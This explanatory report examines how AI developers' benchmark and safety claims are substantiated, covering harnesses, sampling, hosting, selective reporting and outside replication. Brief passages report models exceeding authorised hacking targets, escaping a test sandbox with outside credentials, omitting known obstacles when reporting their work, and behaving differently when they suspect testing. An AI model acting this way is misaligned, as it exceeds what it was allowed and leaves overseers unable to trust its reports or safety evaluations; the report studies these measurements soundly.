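# How safety and benchmark claims by AI developers are substantiated

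## What do AI developers claim, and what would count as evidence?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the large AI models behind chatbots and software agents. When they release a new model, they publish statements about what it can do, how safe it is or how often it fails. In this report, a claim is any such public statement, and its substantiation is the evidence the developer holds when making it. Advertising law gives "substantiation" a stricter meaning.

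The developer usually chooses the test, runs it and writes up the result, so readers depend on the developer throughout. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) treats this as a problem of verifiable claims, defined as falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can judge from evidence and argument. It compares AI with aviation, where passengers trust the norms, laws and institutions behind an aircraft rather than the manufacturer's publicity about safety, and judges the equivalent for AI insufficient.

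### Five kinds of claim

The most familiar kind of claim is the benchmark score. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. In a typical example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch post for the model of that name, reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well a model copes with unfamiliar problems.

Many claims are comparisons with an older model or a rival. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, put the company's new model 5.5 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at 5% of the cost. Some comparisons include no number, as when Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 had the "strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world".

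Other claims concern a safety property, meaning something the model will or will not do. OpenAI gave its models hacking tasks that were very hard or impossible and checked whether the models went beyond the authorized target. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time.

In December 2025 OpenAI reported that the share of ChatGPT responses with at least one error had dropped from 8.8% to 6.2% between two versions, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. OpenAI ran the test with web search on and reasoning at its maximum, and used other AI models to grade the responses.

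Finally, developers make claims about their own processes. Anthropic said in September 2026 that safety work had used roughly 6% of its research computing during one sample week in July (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). No test of a model could confirm this figure. Checking it, and whether that week was typical, would require the company's own usage logs.

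### Where claims appear and who relies on them

When AI developers announce a model in a launch post, a web page meant to win users, they usually also publish a system card, a longer document that reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The two can leave quite different impressions. OpenAI's November launch post leads with cleaner code, better slides and lower cost. In the system card for the same models, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI wrote that the models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests (tests of whether a model acts as its developer and users intend) but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work.

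Some developers also publish a risk report, a periodic document in which they argue how large the risks from their models are. Under Anthropic's policy, a risk report should cover how harm could occur, the evidence on what the model can do, the safeguards and how well they work, and the risk that remains (Samadi, 2026, *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*). A safety case is a more formal, structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A risk report may contain something close to a safety case, but a developer can describe a risk at length without arguing that a particular use is safe.

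Advertisements and headlines have little room for more than the claim itself, and the figures in news reports can differ from the developer's. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* gives the ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, while OpenAI's own page gives 99.9%.

Developers also make claims in a share prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors before it sells shares to the public. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that 93 of the 335 pages in the prospectus Anthropic filed in 2026 deal with risks. One risk is that AI progress could outrun the company's ability to evaluate and safeguard new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The prospectus also contains promotional claims, such as "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology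 in history", a phrase quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

People use these documents to make different decisions. Chan observed in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024) that readers of launch posts use the numbers to judge which company is ahead and which model to use. Investors use the documents to price shares, and regulators may use them to set rules. Brundage and colleagues also include rival developers, who want to know that competitors are not cutting corners on safety before deciding how careful to be.

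### From the claim back to the evidence

To check a claim, a reader has to trace it back to the test it is based on. Samadi calls this six-part path the evidence-to-claim relation and argues that a public document should show enough of it for outsiders to reconstruct it.

Whether a claim can be checked depends on its exact wording. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". A table on the same page includes the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, where GPT-6 Astra scores 61.2 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 65.7. OpenAI never tied its claim to a particular measure, so this result does not refute it, and no result could confirm it. Anthropic stated that its November models did as well as or better than its other recent models on "most alignment measures", a phrase quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude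 Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. That wording leaves open how the models did on the remaining measures.

A model's name often covers several versions, so a precise claim refers to the snapshot tested, a fixed and dated version that is meant not to change. Chan gives an example from early 2024, when Anthropic compared its Claude 3 Opus with scores that OpenAI had published for GPT-4 in March 2023, although newer GPT-4 snapshots were available by then. One of those scored higher than Opus on more than half of the benchmarks on which both had been tested.

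Developers may also test either a bare model or a model with safeguards around it. On OpenAI's internal safety benchmark for computer use, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 22.0% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 2.4%. With an automatic review layer, the rates were 4.3% and 1.8%. Both comparisons are legitimate, but Astra appears about nine times safer than Sol in the first and a little over twice as safe in the second. OpenAI also notes that it ran its tests in a research environment or through its programming interface, where output may differ slightly from what ChatGPT users see.

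The protocol is the set of rules for running the test. Many of these rules are set by the harness, the software around a model during a test, which controls its prompts, tools, memory and number of attempts. *How Claude Fable 5 stacks up against Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5* (Buntz, 2026) reports that when Anthropic switched harnesses, Opus 4.8's score on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 74.6 to 82.7 with no change to the model. The number of attempts also affects scores. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering test, in one try and 99.2% within four.

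Raw results, with the model's answer and grade for each task, would also count as evidence, but they are rarely published. Without them, a headline score can hide differences in how the models were tested, as with OpenAI's 5.5-point lead over Claude Fable 5.2. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model had stepped in. The two models also ran at different reasoning settings, and the measure gave partial credit. With results for each task, anyone could recompute the gap on the 113 tasks that both models completed, and it might turn out larger or smaller.

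Launch posts most often leave out uncertainty. Anthropic placed its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and most of the scenarios could be solved only by breaking out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, against 21% for its predecessor and 3.3% for Opus 5.5. Mythos 5.2 did so in over 300 fewer scenarios than its predecessor, a difference far too large to be due to chance, but in only about four fewer than Opus 5.5, which a second run could easily reverse.

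Deciding whether a test result supports a broader claim takes judgement about whether the test measures what it is supposed to measure, which researchers call construct validity. On Anthropic's internal benchmark of known software flaws, Mythos 5.2 found 10.2% more flaws than Opus 5.5, but Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) points to a footnote in which Anthropic rated the two models roughly on par in its other evaluations. The claim that Mythos 5.2 finds 10.2% more flaws on this benchmark is therefore well supported, but the claim that it is better at finding flaws in general is much less so.

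Safety claims pose an added difficulty because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Anthropic found that its November models voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and it told investors that such awareness puts "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". The final step, from results to a verdict such as "low risk", is even less rigorous. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi writes that Anthropic's borderline threshold decisions are "ultimately a function of vibes", but calls most of them good.

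### Grades of evidence

It helps to rank evidence by how hard it would be for the developer to be wrong, or to flatter itself, without anyone noticing.

The weakest kind of claim is a bare assertion, such as Anthropic's phrase "of any model in the world". A self-reported score is better, because a number can at least turn out to be false. A growing share of scores is now self-reported in company posts. Some come from benchmarks that nobody else can run, such as OpenAI's internal GDPval v2 for office work.

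A score with a reproducible protocol is stronger evidence still. The developer uses public tasks and discloses the model snapshot, harness and settings so that outsiders can repeat the test, though this helps only if somebody does. On OSWorld, a test of computer use, the benchmark's creators reproduced the Claude scores that OpenAI cites in its comparison.

Stronger than that is a test by a third-party assessor, an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its evidence. How much weight the test carries depends largely on who the assessor is. Anthropic cites a security firm which found that every other leading model it had tried missed one in six of the bugs that Mythos 5.2 found. Anthropic does not name the firm, so readers cannot question it, and the finding carries little more weight than Anthropic's own word. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, put its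 name to a statement that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its bug-discovery figures compared with the previous version. Mozilla has worked closely with Anthropic all year, so it is not a disinterested party, but it knows its own browser.

Outsiders with access to a developer's internal material can check more, because some claims concern things the developer doesn't release. The evaluation group METR estimated that AI speeds up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. thezvi used that estimate, which depended on METR's access, to dispute Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed one of its thresholds for autonomy. The dispute is not settled, because the estimate concerned a different internal model, though thezvi considers the two reasonably close in ability.

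The strongest evidence is a track record of results from real use or repeated testing, reported over time by a consistent method. Current claims only approach this. For example, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early testing across three of its products. That is closer to real use than a benchmark, but Anthropic did the counting itself over a short period, and the count does not show which blocks were justified.

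The ranking reflects how far a reader can trust a result, but not whether the result is relevant to the claim. A careful internal test of what the developer claims can be better evidence than an outsider's test of something else.

### An invented example: "our assistant is 98% accurate"

Suppose a company sells an assistant that answers customers' billing questions and advertises it as 98% accurate. So far, the company has given no evidence for this claim. When asked for evidence, the company says that the assistant answered 490 of 500 test questions correctly.

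That helps, but a score from 500 questions is still uncertain. If they were a random sample, the usual 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 96.4% to 98.9%, so the assistant could be wrong as rarely as once in 90 answers or as often as once in 28. A test with 49 right answers out of 50 would also give 98%, but its interval would run from about 89.5% to 99.6%.

It matters even more whether the 98% counts single statements or whole answers. If it counts statements and a typical answer contains ten, about 18% of answers contain at least one error, assuming errors are independent. The figure may also exclude refusals. An assistant that declines a fifth of all questions and gets 98% of the others right has correctly answered only 78% of all questions. And if an AI model graded the answers and misjudged 3% of them, its error rate is higher than the 2% error rate it was meant to measure.

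The company would still have to answer these questions:

- Which snapshot did it test, and do customers get that one today?
- Did the assistant have the same instructions, tools and safeguards in the test as in the product?
- Who wrote the 500 questions, and do they resemble what customers ask?
- Could the questions or answers have been in the training data, or within the assistant's reach during the test (the problem known as contamination)?
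- Did the company run the test once, or several times and publish the best run?
- How serious were the ten errors? A wrong opening hour and a wrong refund are not the same.
- How often do human staff get the same questions right?
- Has anyone outside the company repeated the test?

With those answers, the company could make a more specific claim: "In October, the version of our assistant that customers now use answered 490 of 500 billing questions correctly. We drew the questions at random from September's customer chats, and two staff members graded every answer." The score would still be self-reported, and a customer whose questions differ from September's could see a different rate.

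## How is a benchmark score produced, and what can change it?

To produce a benchmark score, a tester chooses the tasks, writes a prompt around each one, runs the model inside a harness, grades the answers and averages the grades. The benchmark's name specifies only some of these choices, so two testers can report scores on the same benchmark after running quite different tests.

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* has some of the most useful measurements of how much the choices made in running a benchmark affect the score. Epoch AI is a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of developers, and most of its examples come from two tests. GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software bugs for a model to fix, and automated tests check the fixes. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that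 the company stopped reporting results on the test partly because models had seen some of the problems in training. SWE-bench Verified is still the best-documented case of how test conditions vary.

### Tasks, prompts and sampling settings

Testers do not always run every task. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench tasks for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure problems. Anthropic ran 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for Claude 4, according to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, an essay by the person who wrote OpenAI's critique of the benchmark. A model that solves 382 of 477 tasks scores 80%, but its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 76.4%, if it failed the 23 missing tasks, to 81%, if it solved them all. Tasks that break a tester's infrastructure are unlikely to be typical, so a reader can't assume that the model would have solved 80% of them.

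The prompt is the text that presents the task to the model. Epoch AI compared four software libraries that run GPQA Diamond and found that the wording of the instructions differs in each. Some tell the model to think step by step, and others just ask for a letter. The libraries also differ in temperature, a setting that controls the randomness in the model's choice of words. One uses 0 by default, two use 0.5 and one uses 1.

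Epoch AI ran OpenAI's gpt-oss model on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures, and average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when Epoch AI kept the implementation the same. The wording of the prompt therefore probably matters little for current models on a simple test like this one, although The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* presents the range as an effect of configuration.

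Prompts can matter much more on long tasks. For FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra extra instructions to reuse existing code and avoid unnecessary test files. OpenAI says that the instructions resemble those in its Codex product and that it did not optimise them for the benchmark, but running FrontierCode without them is a different test.

### The harness

On tasks where a model acts over many steps, the harness has a larger effect than the prompt or the temperature. Switching harnesses changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Epoch AI calls the choice of harness the biggest single influence on performance in the test. Developers also change their own harnesses between releases. Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a planning tool for SWE-bench but dropped it for Claude 4.

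Testers can compare models by running them all in one plain harness, such as mini-SWE-agent, but measuring the most a model can do requires something closer to a finished product, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. Tailoring the harness to each model improves the model's performance, but it makes scores hard to compare, and testers may end up tuning the harness to the benchmark.

The programming interface between harness and model can also change the result. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer Responses interface. The Chinese developer MiniMax reports a 23-point gap between its own interface and the generic one on tau-bench, in which a model deals with a simulated user. Independent testers' scores can therefore be too low. Epoch AI's documentation for its benchmark runs lists the older Chat Completions interface for OpenAI's models, although OpenAI advises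 developers who want the best performance not to use it.

### The company that hosts the model

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so many companies host the same one and sell access to it. Epoch AI ran five such models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, kept everything else constant and averaged four runs for each. Every model's score varied with the host. According to The Decoder's reading of the charts, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% with some of its 15 hosts and below 40% with others.

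Epoch AI traced much of this to faults in the service. Some hosts rejected requests when too many arrived, returned empty answers or cut answers off early. Some had a lower limit on answer length than they advertised. In one case Amazon's service did not receive the setting for how much reasoning the model should do, so all three levels performed the same. Epoch AI retried a failed request up to three times and then counted it as a wrong answer, which it does not do in regular testing. The lowest scores therefore reflect unreliable hosting more than GLM-4.6's ability to answer science questions.

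Artificial Analysis found a smaller gap when it ran gpt-oss-120b 32 times per host on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports the results. The median score was 93.3% at eight hosts, 83.3% at Google Vertex and 80.0% at Amazon. Two of the eight, Groq and Microsoft's Azure, had started lower and improved, so hosts can fix at least part of the problem. Until they do, closed models may look further ahead of open ones than they are, because testers usually use closed models through the developer's own service. *How far behind are open models* raises this possibility for private benchmarks, whose owners may avoid open-model developers' own services to keep their questions secret.

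### Attempts, limits and grading

A tester also decides how many attempts the model gets at each task and how to count them. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving any task on one try. The chance that it fails all four of four attempts is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. If one success in four attempts is enough, the model's score is about 76%.

That calculation treats attempts as independent, but in practice a model tends to fail the same tasks repeatedly. On the reverse-engineering test SRE-Bench, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If the attempts had been independent, it would have solved about 96% within four. Roughly seven in ten of the tasks it failed in one attempt were still unsolved after four. A reader therefore can't convert a four-attempt score into a single-attempt score, or the reverse, without the underlying data.

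The opposite rule counts a task only if the model succeeds every time. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts in AA-AnalystAgent, a test of work with real spreadsheets and reports. The model failed each of the other questions at least once, so its average score per attempt must be between 62.5% and 92.5%. A hacker who can try an exploit repeatedly cares about one success in many, while an accountant would care more about getting the right answer every time.

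Developers can also use majority voting, in which the model answers each question many times and only its most common answer counts. For AIME, OpenAI used 64 answers per question with its o1 model and eight with o3. If a model gets a question right 60% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, a majority vote with ties broken at random is right about 71% of the time with eight answers and about 95% of the time with 64. Voting lowers accuracy on questions that the model usually gets wrong, but it can raise the total score considerably.

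When a model reaches a limit on time, length or spending before it finishes a task, the task can be scored as a failure. When Epoch AI tested model hosts, it stopped each answer after ten minutes. It also found that gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) to do the science benchmark GPQA Diamond properly, so it excluded hosts with lower limits. Including them would have lowered the model's score.

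Grading is simplest when a program can check the answer, as with multiple-choice letters or automated software tests. For free text, testers often use another AI model as the grader. Epoch AI warns that the choice of this model can have a sizable effect on the score, though it gives no figure. A single score can depend on several decisions. When OpenAI compared models on HealthBench Professional, a medical test, it used its own GPT-5.4 to grade Claude's answers and adjusted the scores for length. When Claude Fable 5.1 refused a question, OpenAI substituted an answer from Claude Opus 5, so Fable's score partly reflects Opus 5's answers.

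### Averaging and chance

A model can give different answers to the same question, so its score can change from run to run. LayerLens, a company that sells model evaluation, ran Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max on SWE-bench Verified twice in June 2026 with the same harness. LayerLens' *What a benchmark score actually measures* reports scores of 70.6% and 72.8%, a difference of 11 tasks out of 500.

Averaging several runs reduces this noise. Developers use very different numbers of runs, and a developer sometimes changes the number between releases. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic averaged five runs for Claude Opus 4.5, 25 for Opus 4.6 and five again for Opus 4.7.

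Reporting the best run instead of the average raises the score. OpenAI says the scores in its GPT-6 Astra launch post are "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result across settings for how long the model thinks. If six settings were equally good and random variation between runs had a standard deviation of two points, the best of the six would be about 2.5 points above the true value on average. A rival model with only one published setting would not get this increase.

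More runs do not reduce a second source of error, the limited number of questions. GPQA Diamond's 198 questions are a small sample of the science questions one could ask. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 85%, this is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 198), or about 2.5 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 80% to 90%.

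Now suppose a rival model scores 88%. Because both scores are uncertain, the standard error of the difference is about 3.4 points, which is larger than the three-point gap. Two equally good models answering separate sets of questions would score at least three points apart nearly 40% of the time.

In a paired comparison, the tester gives both models the same questions and looks only at those that one model got right and the other got wrong, since the rest don't show which model is better. A three-point gap on GPQA Diamond is six questions. If there are only six such questions and the higher-scoring model got all six right, the result is fairly convincing, because chance would produce a split that lopsided only about 3% of the time. If there are 40 and the split is 23 to 17, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 43% of the time. The headline scores are 85% and 88% in both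 cases, so readers need the results for each question to distinguish them.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3 with which OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 involved several of these choices. The benchmark consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the benchmark, ran the tests itself on unpublished tasks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for two harnesses.

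The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own tools for managing long sessions. For Astra, it keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations into summaries (OpenAI calls this compaction).

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Adapter (rounded) |
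|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Astra scores 34 points higher with the adapter at no reasoning effort than it does in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The effort setting hardly changes the score with the adapter, but it changes the score by up to 45 points without it. The adapter is also cheaper at every setting. The two figures in launch coverage come from different effort settings in the table. Engadget printed the 98.6% result at maximum effort, and OpenAI's 99.9% is the result at high effort.

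ARC Prize's testing policy specifies a single run per setting, with no averaging, so small differences in the table mean little. The drop from 35.2% with no reasoning to 17.5% at low effort is harder to attribute to chance, and ARC Prize does not explain it. The policy also caps each run at $10,000, but each of the twelve Astra runs cost more than $17,000. If ARC Prize had enforced the cap, it might have had no complete score to report.

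ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it gives every model the same minimal interface, which makes scores comparable across developers. ARC Prize also believes that a truly general AI should be able to decide for itself what to remember. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test with Duke University that supports caution about custom harnesses, because a hand-built harness supplied much of the skill. With that harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game that the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

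OpenAI had made the opposite case two months earlier, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and runs them that way in ChatGPT and Codex. With retained reasoning and compaction turned on, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI concluded that testers should use these settings because they best match what users get.

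OpenAI had an obvious interest in the result because Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 held the official record at 30.2%, but OpenAI's argument is still good. The Duke result counts against harnesses built for particular games, whereas retained reasoning and compaction are general features that any customer can turn on. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, made the same distinction in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rejected harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. People who play the games also remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so a harness that deletes a model's reasoning does not treat models and humans equally.

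However, ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that the adapter preserves, and each developer designs its own version. An adapter score therefore measures a model together with its developer's software. Customers buy that combination, but the score is a poor guide to the model alone.

Comparing one kind of score with the other is harder to defend. OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, with a footnote on Astra's harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. On that harness, the improvement is about 55 points instead of 92, which is still very large.

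The harness can change which model ranks first. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% in the Standard harness, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, below Astra's 100%. That score presumably also used an adapter, since it is far above Fable 5.2's Standard score. ARC Prize now publishes both adapter and Standard scores with labels, which is the right policy.

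### What a score has to state

A reader can interpret a score only if the tester states at least the following:

- the exact model snapshot, its reasoning effort and the company that hosted it
- the version of the benchmark, the number of tasks that the tester ran and any that it changed or left out
- the harness, including its tools, its handling of memory and any special instructions
- the number of attempts per task, and whether the score counts the average, the best, the majority or only unanimous success
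- the limits on time, tokens and cost, and how the tester scored unfinished tasks
- the method of grading, with the name of any AI model that did the grading
- the number of full runs, whether the score is their average or the best of them, and the standard error

To compare two models, the tester has to give these details for both, along with the number of tasks that only one of them solved.

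## Do published scores hold up when outsiders test them?

Many published scores hold up when outsiders test them. Epoch AI compared published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, with scores it measured itself. It used the best-performing model it had tested from each of eight developers.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Gap (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
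| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 0.82 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 0.32 |

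Epoch AI divided each gap by the standard error of its own score to judge whether the gap was larger than chance would produce. For Llama 4 Maverick, the gap and the standard error were both 2.8, so the result (the z-statistic) was 1. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 32% of the time. Researchers usually call a difference significant when this probability, the p-value, is below 5%, and none of the eight p-values was close to that.

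The test could have missed modest inflation, because a published score had to differ from Epoch AI's by roughly four to six points to count as significant. Comparing results question by question could have detected smaller differences, since the developers used the same questions. But the published scores were only 0.7 points higher on average, which suggests little exaggeration. The comparison covers a single benchmark, and the Mistral figure came from a third party that the company had endorsed.

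*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), provides a second check, on long software tasks. SWE-Bench Pro is a set of 731 public tasks that the data company Scale AI designed as a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. CAIS tested three OpenAI models and two Anthropic models, and all five results were within four points of the published scores. Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher in CAIS's test (56.7%) than in Anthropic's (53.4%).

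CAIS came close to OpenAI's published scores only when it used Codex, OpenAI's own harness. In a plain harness, GPT-5.4 mini scored 38.3%, 16 points below the published 54.4%. With Codex, it scored 50.7%. A tester who had used only the plain harness could easily have accused OpenAI of inflating its score.

When a published score misleads, it is usually still a real test result. The problem may be that a different model produced it, the developer left out worse results, the model could access the answers, or the test was faulty.

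### A different version of the model

In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Users were confused because the released model seemed worse than some that ranked below it. According to the news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the likely reason was that Meta had submitted a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality". The released version ranked 32nd when the leaderboard added it.

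Meta replied that it experiments with many custom variants and had tuned this one for chat. Its launch material had mentioned an experimental chat version in small print. Meta also denied a rumour that it had trained the models on test questions.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results, as quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. This is the most direct statement from anyone at the company, but it is not a first-hand account. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that LeCun had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the original Llama. He was also leaving after a falling-out, to found a company pursuing an alternative to such models.

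Maverick's GPQA Diamond score held up in Epoch AI's comparison, so a developer can publish a fair score on one benchmark and a misleading one on another.

OpenAI's o3 is a less clear-cut case. In December 2024, OpenAI said that o3 had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI maintains. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and measured a score of about 10%.

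Epoch AI suggested several reasons for the difference. OpenAI might have used a stronger internal harness or given the model more computing time. It had probably also used an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI used 290. ARC Prize, which had also tested o3 in December, said the released version was a different model tuned for chat and product use. An OpenAI researcher confirmed that the company had optimised the released version for speed and everyday tasks.

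The change in problems can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If the larger set contained all 180, the same model under the same conditions would have scored at least 45 out of 290, or 15.5%, even if it had failed every added problem. The model, the harness or the computing time must also have differed.

OpenAI had said in December that o3's FrontierMath score came from aggressive computing settings. The score was probably genuine, and OpenAI disclosed the most important condition, but people who used o3 in April did not get the system that had produced it. Epoch AI acknowledges in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* that OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, but outsiders would find it hard to rule that out.

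### Choosing which results to publish

A developer can give a flattering picture using only accurate scores, by choosing which ones to publish. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected every benchmark that 11 large developers mentioned when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 146 (63.2%) each appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 appeared for just one model. The most popular, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared for fewer than half of the models.

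So for most of these benchmarks, readers cannot compare a developer's score with a rival's. In 36 cases, developers reported their own models' scores on a benchmark they had built or helped build. None of the 231 tested for safety problems such as bias.

Developers also describe the same benchmark differently from one launch to the next. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that cited it presented it that way. Others used it as evidence of reasoning, and xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

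Baack and colleagues looked only at announcements, not system cards, and they could not see which tests developers had run without reporting the results. Their data therefore can't prove that developers hide bad scores.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found more direct evidence of selection on Chatbot Arena. The Arena let developers test several private variants of a model at once and publish only the score of the one they released. Between January and March 2025, the study identified 27 private variants from Meta, shortly before Llama 4 came out, and 10 from Google.

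This practice inflates scores even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose ten variants have the same true rating, and the measured rating of each differs from it by an independent, normally distributed error with standard error σ. The best of the ten falls below the true rating plus *z*σ only if all ten do, which has probability Φ(*z*)¹⁰, where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a single error is less than *z* standard errors. This probability is 50% when Φ(*z*) is 0.933, or *z* = 1.50, so half the time the best of the ten scores at least 1.5 standard errors above the true rating. The average excess is slightly higher, 1.54 standard errors, because the best score is occasionally far above the true rating.

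Reporting the best of two variants raises a score by 0.56 standard errors on average, and reporting the best of 27 raises it by about 2.0, so most of the increase comes from the first few variants. Picking the best result from several reasoning settings, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra, raises a score in the same way.

Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one of their own models to the Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a 95% interval of about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. With that much error, the highest-scoring of ten equally good variants would gain about 17 points by chance, and the highest of 27 about 22. A 17-point lead means winning only about 52% of votes against the other model, but it is enough to move up several places.

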